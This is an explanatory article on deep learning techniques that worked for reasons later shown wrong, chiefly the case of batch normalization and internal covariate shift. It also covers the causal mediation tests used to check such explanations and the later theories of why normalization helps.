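# Deep learning techniques that worked for reasons later shown wrong

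## What it means for a technique to work for a stated reason

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind today's language models and image classifiers, trains neural networks with many layers. Much of its practical knowledge consists of techniques, which are changes to a network or to how it learns that speed up training or improve results on new data. Researchers usually publish a technique with an explanation of why it helps. Some of the best-known explanations later failed when other researchers tested them, but the techniques still worked and stayed in use. For example, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents batch normalization as a powerful tool but adds that the original motivation for it "seems not to be a valid explanation".

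### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a calculation, done in layers, with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its parameters, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the results, which are called activations. The part of a layer that computes one activation is called a unit, or neuron.

Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A training step moves every parameter slightly against its slope, and the learning rate sets how far. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small sample of examples, called a batch, for each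 step. A network overfits when it learns patterns peculiar to its training examples and therefore does worse on new examples than on those it trained on.

Language models go through two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, using a very large collection of it. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, including training meant to make the model follow instructions, solve problems and avoid doing harm.

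### From technique to mediator to benefit

The explanation offered for a technique is usually that it changes some quantity and that this change produces the benefit. The whole chain is the technique's stated mechanism, and the quantity is the mediator. Batch normalization, for example, rescales each activation to mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. In its stated mechanism, the benefit is faster and steadier training, and the mediator is internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs caused by updates to earlier layers.

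The term mediator comes from statistics, where people have long asked the same question about therapies, school programmes and news stories. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) defines a causal mechanism as the process through which a treatment affects an outcome. It starts from a common criticism of experiments, that comparing treated with untreated subjects can show that a treatment works but not how. Training one network with a technique and another without it is an experiment of this kind. A better score for the first network is good evidence that the technique works but very weak evidence for the stated explanation, because every rival explanation also predicts a better score.

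A stated mechanism can fail in four ways. First, the technique may not change the mediator, the quantity it is supposed to work through, or may push it in the wrong direction. Second, the mediator may change as promised, but the benefit may not depend on that change. Third, the mediator may contribute something while most of the benefit arises another way. The explanation is then incomplete rather than false, and the size of the gap has to be measured. Fourth, nobody may have defined the mediator well enough to measure it. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) makes this criticism of internal covariate shift, which it calls "only vaguely defined" and therefore hard to falsify. Defenders of a vague explanation can answer any unwelcome measurement by proposing a different definition. A critic can supply a precise definition and test it, but the result holds only for that definition.

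### Four tests

A measurement test checks whether the technique changes the mediator at all. It is usually the easiest test to run, and a clear negative result rules out the stated reason, provided the mediator was measured well. Maric, Wiers and Prins (2012) warn in *Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis* that a poor measure can hide a real mediator.

A positive result establishes much less, because a treatment can change both the proposed mediator and the outcome without the mediator affecting the outcome. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment on attitudes to immigration in which participants who read a negative news story with a picture of a Latino man showed the most anxiety and the most opposition to immigration. The anxiety may have caused the opposition, but the story might instead have persuaded readers that immigration is costly, and that belief could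 have raised both. Imai and colleagues show that when the mediator and outcome each take two values, the range of mediated effects consistent with such an experiment always includes zero. Without further assumptions, researchers therefore cannot tell from the data even whether the mediated effect is positive or negative.

Selective neurons, units that activate for one output class, are an example from deep learning. Good performance did not depend on them, though they were easy to measure and looked like a promising way to understand what a network had learned. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that one group of researchers found that these neurons damage performance, and another found that they are left over from early training.

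Blocking and substitution tests intervene on the mediator itself. In a blocking test, the experimenter applies the technique but prevents the mediator from changing, then checks whether the benefit survives. In a substitution test, the experimenter leaves out the technique, changes the mediator by some other means, and checks whether the benefit appears. Maric and colleagues describe the same two tests in clinical research as "blockage" and "enhancement" designs. A blockage design might treat anxiety without the exercises against distorted thinking, and an enhancement design might assign depressed patients to different amounts of physical activity when activity is the supposed reason a therapy works.

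Researchers now use both tests on the insides of trained networks. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an experiment on an image classifier's filters, which are small pattern detectors. The experimenters selected filters that seemed to go with a given class and amplified them to see whether the classifier would switch its answer to that class. Separately, they silenced eight of them to see whether it would stop recognising ordinary images of the class. The selected filters beat randomly chosen ones by 69.6 percentage points on the amplification test and by 34.7 on the silencing test. The tests measure different effects, so there is no reason to expect the two figures to match.

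Substitution can show that changing the mediator is enough to produce the benefit, but not that the technique produces its benefit that way, because the technique may be able to achieve the same result in several ways.

A transfer test applies the technique in a setting where the stated mechanism and its rivals predict different results. Suppose a technique's inventors say it helps by preventing overfitting, while a rival explanation is that it speeds up optimization. With so much data that the network never sees the same example twice, there is little overfitting to prevent. The technique should then do almost nothing if the inventors are right, and help about as much as before if the rival explanation is right. Biderman and colleagues propose a similar test for explanations of trained models, which they think should predict behaviour under controlled shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism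 and break the competing shortcuts. A transfer test does not require direct access to the mediator, so it is useful when the mediator is hard to measure or hold fixed. However, it can only test the stated mechanism against rivals that somebody has thought of, and a new setting always differs from the old one in more ways than the one of interest.

### A technique worth ten points

Suppose a technique raises a network's accuracy from 70% to 80%, and its inventors credit the gain to a mediator. Someone then trains the network with the technique but holds the mediator at the level it has without the technique, and accuracy still reaches 79.5%.

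The total benefit is 10 points, and 9.5 of them remain when the mediator is blocked. The mediator therefore seems to account for about half a point, or 5% of the benefit, and something else accounts for the rest. Even the half point is doubtful after a single run, because changing only the random starting values can easily shift the result by that much.

In symbols, let *Y*(*t*, *m*) be the average accuracy with the technique on (*t* = 1) or off (*t* = 0) and the mediator at level *m*. Let *M*₁ be the level that the mediator takes with the technique and *M*₀ the level that it takes without. Then:

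- total benefit = *Y*(1, *M*₁) − *Y*(0, *M*₀)
- loss under blocking = *Y*(1, *M*₁) − *Y*(1, *M*₀)
- gain under substitution = *Y*(0, *M*₁) − *Y*(0, *M*₀)

Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, describes the loss under blocking as the part of the effect "owed to" mediation and the gain under substitution as the part "explained by" it. The two amounts are equal when the technique and the mediator do not interact, meaning that a given change in the mediator has the same effect with or without the technique. If they do interact, the amounts can differ greatly. Pearl illustrates this with made-up figures for a school programme that raises exam results partly by getting students to do more homework. Homework helps students in the programme a great deal but other students only slightly.

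| Condition | Invented technique: accuracy | Pearl's school programme: pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 24% |
| Technique or programme | 80% | 70% |
| The same, with the mediator held at its old level | 79.5% | 56% |
| Mediator changed, no technique or programme | 70.5%, if there is no interaction | 27.5% |

Holding homework at its old level reduces the programme's 46-point gain by 14 points, about 30%. Extra homework without the programme produces a gain of only 3.5 points, less than 8% of the total. A headteacher who ran only the substitution test would wrongly conclude that homework hardly matters within the programme. For the same reason, the 79.5% in the invented example does not determine the result of a substitution test.

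Blocking can also mislead by itself, in two ways that push the estimate in opposite directions.

The block may also damage the network in ways unrelated to the mediator. Imai and colleagues require that manipulating the mediator in such experiments not affect the outcome by any other path, and they note that strong interventions make this hard to satisfy. If a crude block had brought accuracy down to 75%, the mediator would have appeared to account for half the benefit, although the loss might have come from damage to the network instead. The obvious control is to apply the same block to a network without the technique. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) did this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, and the noise they used as a block stopped the plain network from training entirely. Damage makes a mediator look more important than it is, so a benefit that survives a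 damaging block is, if anything, stronger evidence against the stated mechanism. The exception is a block that happens to help the network. Injected noise, for instance, can reduce overfitting, and that gain could hide a real loss from blocking the mediator.

The other danger is that a different route takes over when the mediator is blocked, which makes the mediator look less important than it normally is. The best-documented cases come from ablation, which means deleting a component of a trained model to see what it did. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between positions in the text) was ablated, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual attention heads, the parallel parts of such a layer, and describes the repair as imperfect and noisy.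 Both papers studied models that had already been trained. A network trained under a block from the start has all of training to find another route, so the problem could well be worse there. If that happened here, the 79.5% result shows that the technique can deliver nearly all its benefit without the mediator, but it does not quite show that the mediator contributes nothing when it isn't blocked. If a substitution test then raised accuracy from 70% to 77%, it would be sensible to conclude that the benefit has two routes, either of which is nearly enough by itself.

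When later components seem to take over from a blocked one, some of their apparent compensation may have been present before the block. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers turned down the signal in those neurons by degrees, from its normal strength through zero to full reversal. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of these, 52 already opposed the signal in the untouched model, and their opposition shrank as the signal did; no reserve component switched on. This matters for blocking tests because setting a component to zero, setting it to its average and swapping in its value from another input change the signal by different amounts, and can lead to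 different conclusions about the same component.

This is why the experimenter in the invented example held the mediator "at the level it has without the technique". *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) distinguishes a treatment's effect when the experimenter fixes the mediator at a chosen level from its effect when the mediator keeps its natural level, and describes the natural version as closer to the underlying mechanism. Pearl gives an extreme case: if an outcome requires both treatment and mediator, the treatment has no effect when the mediator is held at zero but does have one when it is held high. The natural level is hard to impose on human subjects, because nobody can rerun a person's history without the treatment. With a neural network, an experimenter can record the mediator during a training run without the technique, then try to impose the recorded values on a run that uses the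 technique and has the same starting parameters and batches. This is hard when the mediator is a property of thousands of activations at once.

### Techniques whose benefit was never there

All four tests apply only to techniques that provide a benefit. If a technique never worked, or its advantage disappears under a fair comparison, its stated mechanism may also be wrong, but the more important error was the earlier claim that it helped.

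Optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates, are a good example. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 of them for pretraining language models, where AdamW is the usual choice. Many of the speedups over AdamW reported in earlier work came from tuning AdamW poorly, and fair tuning removed most of the apparent advantage. The best alternatives kept a modest speedup, which shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists what a strong AdamW baseline needs, including a tuned learning rate, warmup length and decay schedule, and recommends comparable tuning budgets for AdamW and its competitors.

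*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) distinguishes two faults: failing to identify the source of an empirical gain, and failing to separate explanation from speculation. It makes sense to check the source first, because there may be little gain to explain. If careful tuning alone had brought the invented network to 79.5%, the technique's gain would have been half a point instead of ten, leaving almost no effect for a mediator to account for.

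## Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

*Understanding Batch Normalization* reports little disagreement among researchers that batch normalization speeds up training, allows higher learning rates and improves accuracy on new data. Researchers disagree about why it has these effects. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the technique in *Batch Normalization*, whose subtitle attributes the faster training to a reduction in internal covariate shift.

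### The algorithm

Batch normalization treats each unit separately. Suppose a batch contains four examples and one unit produces the activations 2, 4, 6 and 8 on them. Their mean *μ* is 5. Their squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance *σ*², the average of those, is also 5. The algorithm subtracts the mean from each activation and divides by the square root of the variance, about 2.24:

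*x̂*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*)

The results are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which have mean 0 and variance 1. The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero when all the activations in a batch are equal.

Next comes a learned scale *γ* and a learned shift *β*:

*y*ᵢ = *γx̂*ᵢ + *β*

With *γ* = 2 and *β* = 1, the unit passes on −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68. Ioffe and Szegedy added this step because a fixed mean and variance could limit what a layer can compute. Setting *γ* to √5 and *β* to 5 restores the original 2, 4, 6 and 8, so training can undo the normalization wherever that lowers the loss.

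The gradient calculation has to account for the normalization. Suppose a layer adds a learned constant, called a bias, to its activations just before normalization. Raising the bias by 3 turns 2, 4, 6 and 8 into 5, 7, 9 and 11, but subtracting the new mean of 8 cancels the change. A gradient that ignored the normalization would still point towards a higher bias, so the bias would grow without limit while the loss stayed the same. Ioffe and Szegedy's models diverged in their first experiments, when they computed the normalization outside the gradient step, so they made it part of the network.

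The output for an example therefore depends on the rest of its batch. An activation of 8 becomes 1.34 in the batch above, but −0.45 in a batch of 6, 8, 10 and 12. This adds mild noise during training, and Ioffe and Szegedy found that it reduced overfitting. As *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out, batches of one are a problem because a single activation equals its own mean and so always comes out as 0.

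After training, the prediction for one image should not depend on the other images in its batch, so the network switches to a fixed mean and variance for each unit, usually running averages of the values from training batches. With a mean of 5.2 and a variance of 6.5, an activation of 8 always becomes about 1.10 before the learned scale and shift.

### The argument of 2015

In statistics, covariates are input variables, and covariate shift occurs when a system is given inputs with a different distribution from those it learned on. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which still presents batch normalization as the solution to internal covariate shift, gives the example of a network trained on crisp white digits on a black background and then used on fuzzy digits on a grey one. Adjusting the mean and variance of the new images would bring them closer to the training images.

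Ioffe and Szegedy applied this idea inside the network. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Cut the network in two at any layer. The earlier part turns the network's input into activations *x*, and the later part turns *x* into a loss.
2. A gradient step on the later part is exactly the step that a separate network would take if *x* were its data.
3. Properties of data that help a separate network to train should therefore help the later part too. One of these is a distribution that stays fixed.
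4. The distribution of *x* does not stay fixed, because every training step also changes the earlier part. The later part has to keep readjusting, which slows training down.
5. Normalization fixes the mean and variance of *x*, which reduces the shift and so speeds training up.

They call the movement in step 4 internal covariate shift, which they define as any change in the distribution of activations caused by parameter updates during training. They also worried specifically about the sigmoid, an S-shaped function then common in neural networks. A sigmoid is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs, so its gradient there is close to zero. If activations drift into these flat regions, the layers below receive almost no gradient.

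The claim about the gradient step is a mathematical fact. Writers have since often repeated the claim that later layers lose time readjusting, but it is only plausible. *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025), for instance, says that a later layer's update is already out of date when it takes effect, because the earlier layers have changed in the same step.

In ordinary covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not, so a grey 7 is still a 7. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) includes a similar condition in its definition of internal covariate shift. But there is little reason to expect the condition to hold inside a network, which weakens the analogy with statistics. Suppose an update changes a unit's activations on four images from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 8, 6, 4 and 2. The distribution is the same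 as before, but a later layer that relied on this unit to tell the images apart now receives their values in reverse order. Normalization does not correct this kind of change, and this unit has not shifted under the 2015 definition.

Batch normalization also does not fix the mean and variance of the next layer's inputs, because it scales and shifts the normalized values first. In the worked example, *γ* = 2 and *β* = 1 give those inputs a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, and these values change as training adjusts *γ* and *β*. Ioffe and Szegedy dealt with this by counting the scale and shift as part of the later network. They also acknowledged that the joint distribution of the normalized activations could still change during training.

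### The results of 2015

Ioffe and Szegedy ran their main experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a variant of Inception, a leading image classifier of the time.

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization, 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
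| The same with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The 2.1 million figure is the source of the paper's best-known claim, the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. Batch normalization alone cut the steps by a factor of 2.3. The remaining gain came with a package of changes, including a higher learning rate, no dropout, more thorough shuffling of the examples and less artificial distortion of the images. Some of that gain was also due to batch normalization, because the original network's parameters overflowed at the higher learning rate. An ensemble of six normalized networks then reached a top-5 test error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the five best guesses) of 4.82%, compared with the previous best of 4.94%.

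The evidence about internal covariate shift itself was much more limited. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network with three hidden layers of sigmoid units on handwritten digits, with and without normalization, and plotted how the inputs to one typical unit in the last hidden layer changed over 50,000 steps. The 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles varied considerably without normalization. They were much steadier with it, and the network was more accurate.

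The measurement showed steadier distributions, though only for a single unit. There was no direct evidence that this steadiness made training faster. No experiment changed the amount of shift separately from the normalization, so the steadiness could have caused the better training or merely accompanied it. Ioffe and Szegedy also reported having verified that reduced shift made it possible to train a deep sigmoid network on ImageNet. The network reached 69.8% accuracy with normalization and never did better than chance without it. But this comparison didn't isolate the effect of shift either. Normalization keeps most inputs out of the sigmoid's flat regions whether or not they would have drifted there over time, and this may be enough to explain the result.

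### Adding instability on purpose

Three years later, Santurkar and colleagues tested the missing step. They mainly used a VGG network, a standard image classifier, trained for 15,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Batch normalization made the network train much faster and raised its test accuracy from 80% to 83%.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (2018) first compared how the distributions of sampled activations changed during training in VGG networks with and without batch normalization. The difference in stability looked marginal. The 2015 plot showed a clearer difference, perhaps because it came from a small sigmoid network, which is more prone to drift. Both papers plotted only a few activations. Still, the VGG network benefited from normalization even though normalization hardly seemed to change the stability of its activation distributions.

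In the blocking test, Santurkar and colleagues kept batch normalization but added noise straight after it, so the next layer still received unstable inputs. At every training step they drew a new offset between −0.5 and 0.5 and a new multiplier between 1 and 1.25 for each unit, then varied both slightly from example to example. A normalized activation of 1.34 might become about 2.0 at one step (multiplier 1.2, offset 0.4) and about 0.9 at the next (multiplier 1.0, offset −0.4).

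With noise added, the batch-normalized network had less stable distributions than the plain network, and so more internal covariate shift. It still trained much better than the plain network and almost as well as the batch-normalized network without noise.

The noise was strong enough to matter, since it stopped the plain network in the control experiment from training at all. The comparison used accuracy on the training examples, so reduced overfitting could not have hidden a drop in performance.

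### Measuring the change in gradients

A defender could answer that the mean and variance of activations were never the heart of the matter, and that the real problem is the readjustment forced on later layers. Santurkar and colleagues anticipated this with a second definition, which compares the gradient a layer uses with the gradient it would have used if the earlier layers had already made their updates. Let *W*₁ to *W*ₖ be the parameters of the *k* layers before a training step, and let a plus sign mark their values after it. For layer *i*, with the same batch throughout:

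- *G* = the gradient of *L*(*W*₁, …, *W*ᵢ₋₁, *W*ᵢ, …, *W*ₖ) with respect to *W*ᵢ
- *G*′ = the gradient of *L*(*W*₁⁺, …, *W*ᵢ₋₁⁺, *W*ᵢ, …, *W*ₖ) with respect to *W*ᵢ
- internal covariate shift = ‖*G* − *G*′‖, the length of the difference

Here *L* is the loss. If the earlier layers' updates don't change how layer *i* should be updated, the two gradients are equal and the shift is zero. Unlike the distributional definition, this one can detect the reversal of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Santurkar and colleagues also recorded the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The cosine is the safer comparison because normalization also changes the gradients' lengths.

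If batch normalization reduced this kind of shift, the two gradients should have agreed more closely in normalized networks. The paper reports that the shift often increased instead. On a conference poster, Santurkar and colleagues describe the VGG result more mildly, saying the changes were similar with and without normalization.

The clearest result came from a 25-layer network trained on 1,000 random inputs to reproduce a fixed linear calculation. The network had no non-linear functions between layers and used all the data at every step, so neither non-linearity nor random batch selection could explain a difference between *G* and *G*′. The plain version showed almost no shift throughout training. The normalized version performed far better, even though its two gradients were almost uncorrelated. The poster gives a learning rate of one ten-millionth for both versions. Steps that small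 make the plain network's lack of shift unsurprising, but they do not explain why the normalized network's gradients changed so much.

If internal covariate shift is defined as a change in gradients, this test shows that batch normalization did not help these networks by reducing it. The test does not show whether such a shift is harmful.

### Normalizing in other ways and in fewer places

Santurkar and colleagues also tested variants of batch normalization that centre the activations but divide them by a measure of size other than the standard deviation, such as one based on their absolute values. These variants don't guarantee a steady variance, and the distributions of layer inputs shifted more than in networks without normalization. All of them still performed about as well as batch normalization, and the version based on absolute values did better in the linear network. This suggests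 that the benefit of batch normalization doesn't come from keeping the distributions steady.

*Understanding Batch Normalization* reports a related experiment on a 110-layer network, also trained on CIFAR-10. Normalizing only the output of the last block of layers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full normalization. A single normalization at the end does not directly stabilize the inputs of the hundred or so layers before it, so the result is hard to reconcile with the 2015 argument unless most of the harmful shift happens at the end of the network.

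Another experiment in the same paper is weaker evidence against the 2015 account than it looks. The plain network could train only at a very low learning rate, and a normalized network trained at that same rate did no better. But low learning rates mean small updates, which cause little internal covariate shift. Ioffe and Szegedy had argued that the shift slows training by forcing people to use low rates, so their account also predicts little benefit here.

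### What a defender can still say

The noise in the blocking test differed considerably from natural drift because it was independent from one step to the next and its offsets averaged to zero over time. A layer may learn to ignore such jitter. The drift in the 2015 argument comes from learning itself and could push in one direction for thousands of steps, so a layer cannot average it away. Santurkar and colleagues did not run a closer test, which would record how the distributions move in a plain network and impose the same movements on a normalized one.

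The control experiment may also mean that unstable inputs are harmful, but that batch normalization helps a network tolerate them. Each later normalization layer subtracts the batch mean again, which should remove much of the offset that the noise added earlier. In the plain network, nothing prevents such disturbances from growing from layer to layer. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it replaces the stated mechanism, in which normalization helps by making the inputs stable.

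Huang and Yu (2020), in *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, object to both experiments. They argue that the noise test shows only that batch normalization may help in several ways besides reducing the shift. Their logic is fair, but if the reduction can disappear with almost no loss in performance, it was contributing little that the other ways could not supply. They also argue that gradients are a poor measure of the shift because they are sensitive and take many samples to estimate accurately. This objection applies somewhat to the VGG network but little to the linear one, where every gradient was computed on the whole dataset.

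Huang and Yu define internal covariate shift as a change in distribution, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the values in one distribution must move to turn it into another. Changing the values 2, 4, 6, 8 to 3, 5, 7, 9 gives a distance of 1, and reversing their order gives 0. Huang and Yu prove that this distance has an upper limit with batch normalization but can grow without limit otherwise. For a layer of *d* units with perfectly estimated means and variances, their limit is 2*d* + 2, or 202 for 100 units. They conclude that batch normalization bounds internal covariate shift rather than reducing it, and that the bound is too loose to be useful in large layers. The bound is loose partly because of their proof, since simply pairing the values at random gives a limit of √(2*d*), about 14 for 100 units. Even this tighter limit does not show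 that batch normalization reduced the shift in any actual network.

Huang and Yu also point out, against the original argument, that when gradients vanish, the parameters stop changing and internal covariate shift falls to zero, but the network stops learning. Some shift is therefore necessary for training, so they propose controlling it rather than eliminating it. Their modified technique adds another rescaling step with an adjustable limit on the shift. It was about one percentage point more accurate than ordinary batch normalization in each of three networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. As in 2015, though, better accuracy does not show that controlling the shift caused the improvement.

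Stoica and Simionescu (2023), in *Backforward Propagation (Student Abstract)*, provide the most direct support for the idea that the shift does harm. They left out batch normalization and removed the shift by updating the layers one at a time, starting with the first, and recomputing the gradients after each update. Each layer thus used something very close to *G*′ instead of *G*. In a network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits, this gave faster progress per pass through the data than ordinary training at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.05, and similar results at 0.1.

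This is some evidence that stale gradients hinder training, at least in a very small network. The pattern across learning rates doesn't fit this explanation well, since larger steps should cause more shift and make removing it more valuable. Stoica and Simionescu suggest that the less accurate updates of ordinary training help it escape plateaus, where the loss barely changes. They left a comparison with batch normalization for future work, and the 2018 gradient measurements give no sign that batch normalization removes this kind of shift. Stoica and Simionescu also cite a 2020 paper by Awais, Iqbal and Bae, *Revisiting internal covariate shift for batch normalization*, as claiming that the technique's success is strongly tied to reducing the shift.

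The noise experiment is strong evidence against Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation under its most natural reading, that batch normalization helps by keeping the mean and variance of each layer's inputs steadier. A defender could still argue that the notion was too vague for any experiment to refute, but readings that the experiment doesn't contradict need their own evidence. *Dive into Deep Learning* considers internal covariate shift no more deserving of criticism than thousands of similarly vague claims in the field, which may excuse Ioffe and Szegedy but doesn't support their explanation.

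A narrower kind of drift may better explain why batch normalization helps. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes how activation functions with mostly positive outputs cause a network's weights, the parameters that multiply its activations, to drift steadily negative. Subtracting the mean, as batch normalization does, happens to suppress this drift. Unlike internal covariate shift, weight drift has a definite direction and a known source, so experimenters can measure and block it.

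*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats internal covariate shift as complementary to the explanation Santurkar and colleagues proposed in its place, that normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters move. It adds that smoothness is easier to test directly. Both explanations could be true, but the VGG network kept nearly all the benefit of normalization even when the inputs to its layers were less stable than without normalization, so a reduction in shift can explain little of the benefit there.

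## Later explanations of why normalization helps

### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues followed their case against internal covariate shift with an explanation of their own: batch normalization makes the loss smoother as a function of the parameters. A function *f* is Lipschitz continuous with constant *L* if, for any points *a* and *b*,

|*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)| ≤ *L*‖*a* − *b*‖

If the loss is Lipschitz continuous with constant *L* = 3, for example, moving the parameters by a distance of 0.1 changes the loss by at most 0.3. The gradient can be Lipschitz continuous too, with a constant that limits how fast the slopes change. A gradient gives the slopes at only one point, but a training step relies on them over some distance. If the slopes change slowly, a long step is still safe, so the learning rate can be higher.

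At various steps in training their VGG networks, Santurkar and colleagues moved the parameters along the gradient by up to 0.4 times its length and recorded how much the loss and the gradient varied along the way. The gradient varied far less in the normalized network, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. The loss also varied less, and moving in random directions gave similar results.

The hundredfold figure may exaggerate the gain, because it measures the length of the difference between two gradients. If normalization made every gradient ten times shorter, the difference would also shrink tenfold, even if the gradients' directions changed as much as before. The paper's other gradient measurement, in which only the earlier layers change, showed no gain in stability.

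The accompanying theorem compares two networks with identical weights at a single moment in training, one plain and one with a single batch normalization layer whose learned scale *γ* and shift stay constant. For each unit feeding that layer, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the unit's outputs is at most *γ*²/*σ*² times its value in the plain network, minus two nonnegative terms. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the unit's outputs over the batch. With *γ* = 1 and *σ* = 2, the theorem guarantees at least a fourfold reduction, but with *σ* = 0.5 it allows up to a fourfold increase. Santurkar and colleagues report that *σ* tends to be large in practice. The comparison may still overstate the benefit of normalization, since anyone training the plain network would choose weights suited to it.

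*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* objects that the analysis considers the curvature in only one direction at each point, and that smoothing can improve the speed of gradient descent only by a constant factor. An error that falls as one over the number of steps takes a million steps to reach a millionth, while an error that halves every ten steps takes about 200. Smoothing could halve the million steps, but the error would still fall as one over the number of steps. The theory does have this limit, but that is a weak objection to the explanation, because the benefit that Ioffe and Szegedy measured in 2015 was also a constant factor, a 2.3-fold reduction in steps.

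*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) extends the theory to many normalization layers and proves that the loss can become exponentially smoother as the number of these layers grows. The proof assumes that the activations have large variances.

### Scale invariance and the learning rate

Another explanation starts from Ioffe and Szegedy's observation that the length of a unit's weight vector has no effect on its normalized output. If a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch, multiplying its weights by ten makes it produce 20, 40, 60 and 80, and normalization turns both sets into the same four values.

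The scale of the weights in a normalized layer affects training. When all the weights are ten times larger, a change of 0.1 in one of them has a tenth of the effect, so the gradient is ten times smaller. Each step is then a tenth as long, and the relative change in the weights is a hundredth as large. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, define the effective learning rate as *η*/‖*w*‖², where *η* is the learning rate and *w* is the weight vector.

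This rate adjusts itself. Moving along *w* changes only its length, which leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient must be perpendicular to *w*. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of plain gradient descent always lengthens the vector:

‖*w*_new‖² = ‖*w*‖² + *η*²‖*g*‖²

where *g* is the gradient. Suppose *w* has length 1 and a learning rate that is much too high produces a step of length 3. The new squared length is 10, so the effective learning rate drops to a tenth of its value. Overlarge steps thus reduce the size of later ones.

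Arora and colleagues prove that, with any fixed learning rate for these weights, the smallest gradient that gradient descent on the whole dataset reaches in *T* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. This matches the best known guarantee for a carefully tuned rate. Parameters whose scale matters, such as *γ*, still need a well-chosen rate. The proof also requires a smooth loss, which rules out the ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative inputs with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A gradient near zero doesn't guarantee a good network, and in the paper's experiments the best test accuracy still required tuning.

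*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* describes the same property as a separation of each weight vector's length from its direction. The normalized unit behaves as if its weights were

*w̃* = *g* · *w* / ‖*w*‖ₛ

where *g* is now the learned scale and ‖*w*‖ₛ is the standard deviation of the unit's output before normalization. Training adjusts the direction through *w* and the length through *g*. The paper studies a single unit that learns to separate two classes of normally distributed data, and shows that every point where the gradient is zero lies on one line through the origin, whichever loss the unit uses. Once training has found the direction of that line, only a length remains to be found. With step sizes that adapt suitably, the error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step, where ordinary gradient descent has only a slower guarantee.

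Real data are rarely normally distributed, and on least-squares regression the paper's guarantee is no better in kind than that of ordinary gradient descent. Better support comes from experiments the paper cites, in which weight normalization accelerated training to a similar degree. Weight normalization separates length from direction without using activation statistics.

### Exploding gradients

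*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) challenges the general claim that batch normalization smooths the loss. It analyses very wide networks at the start of training, when the weights are random, and considers only networks without the shortcuts between layers that many deep networks have. In these networks, batch normalization makes gradients grow exponentially on their way back from the last layer to the first, and no choice of initial weight sizes prevents it. Ioffe and Szegedy had instead conjectured that normalized layers might roughly preserve the length of gradients passing through them.

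With the ReLU and large batches, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of π/(π − 1), about 1.47, at each layer. Over 50 layers, the gradient becomes about 14,000 times longer. This happens because ReLU outputs are never negative, so part of the next layer's response is the same for every example. If the initial weights keep the average squared activation at 1, about 0.32 of this comes from the mean over the batch. Normalization subtracts the mean, leaving a variance of 0.68, and then rescales the variance to 1, which multiplies the gradient's squared length by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. In the 2018 theorem, this is the case where *σ* is smaller than *γ* and the bound allows gradients to grow. Than's assumption of large variances excludes this case.

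In experiments on handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues could not train normalized networks of more than about 50 layers. Networks of 10 to 50 layers did train despite exploding gradients. The enormous gradients of the first step make the early layers' weights very large, and because of scale invariance, larger weights receive smaller gradients, so later gradients are manageable. In deeper networks, the gradients shrink too much, and the earliest layers hardly change after the first step.

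### Residual networks

Normalized networks with 1,000 layers can be trained if they are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The skip connection carries the input forward unchanged, and the residual branch computes the correction. In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) track the variance of the activations at the start of training to explain why normalization helps these networks.

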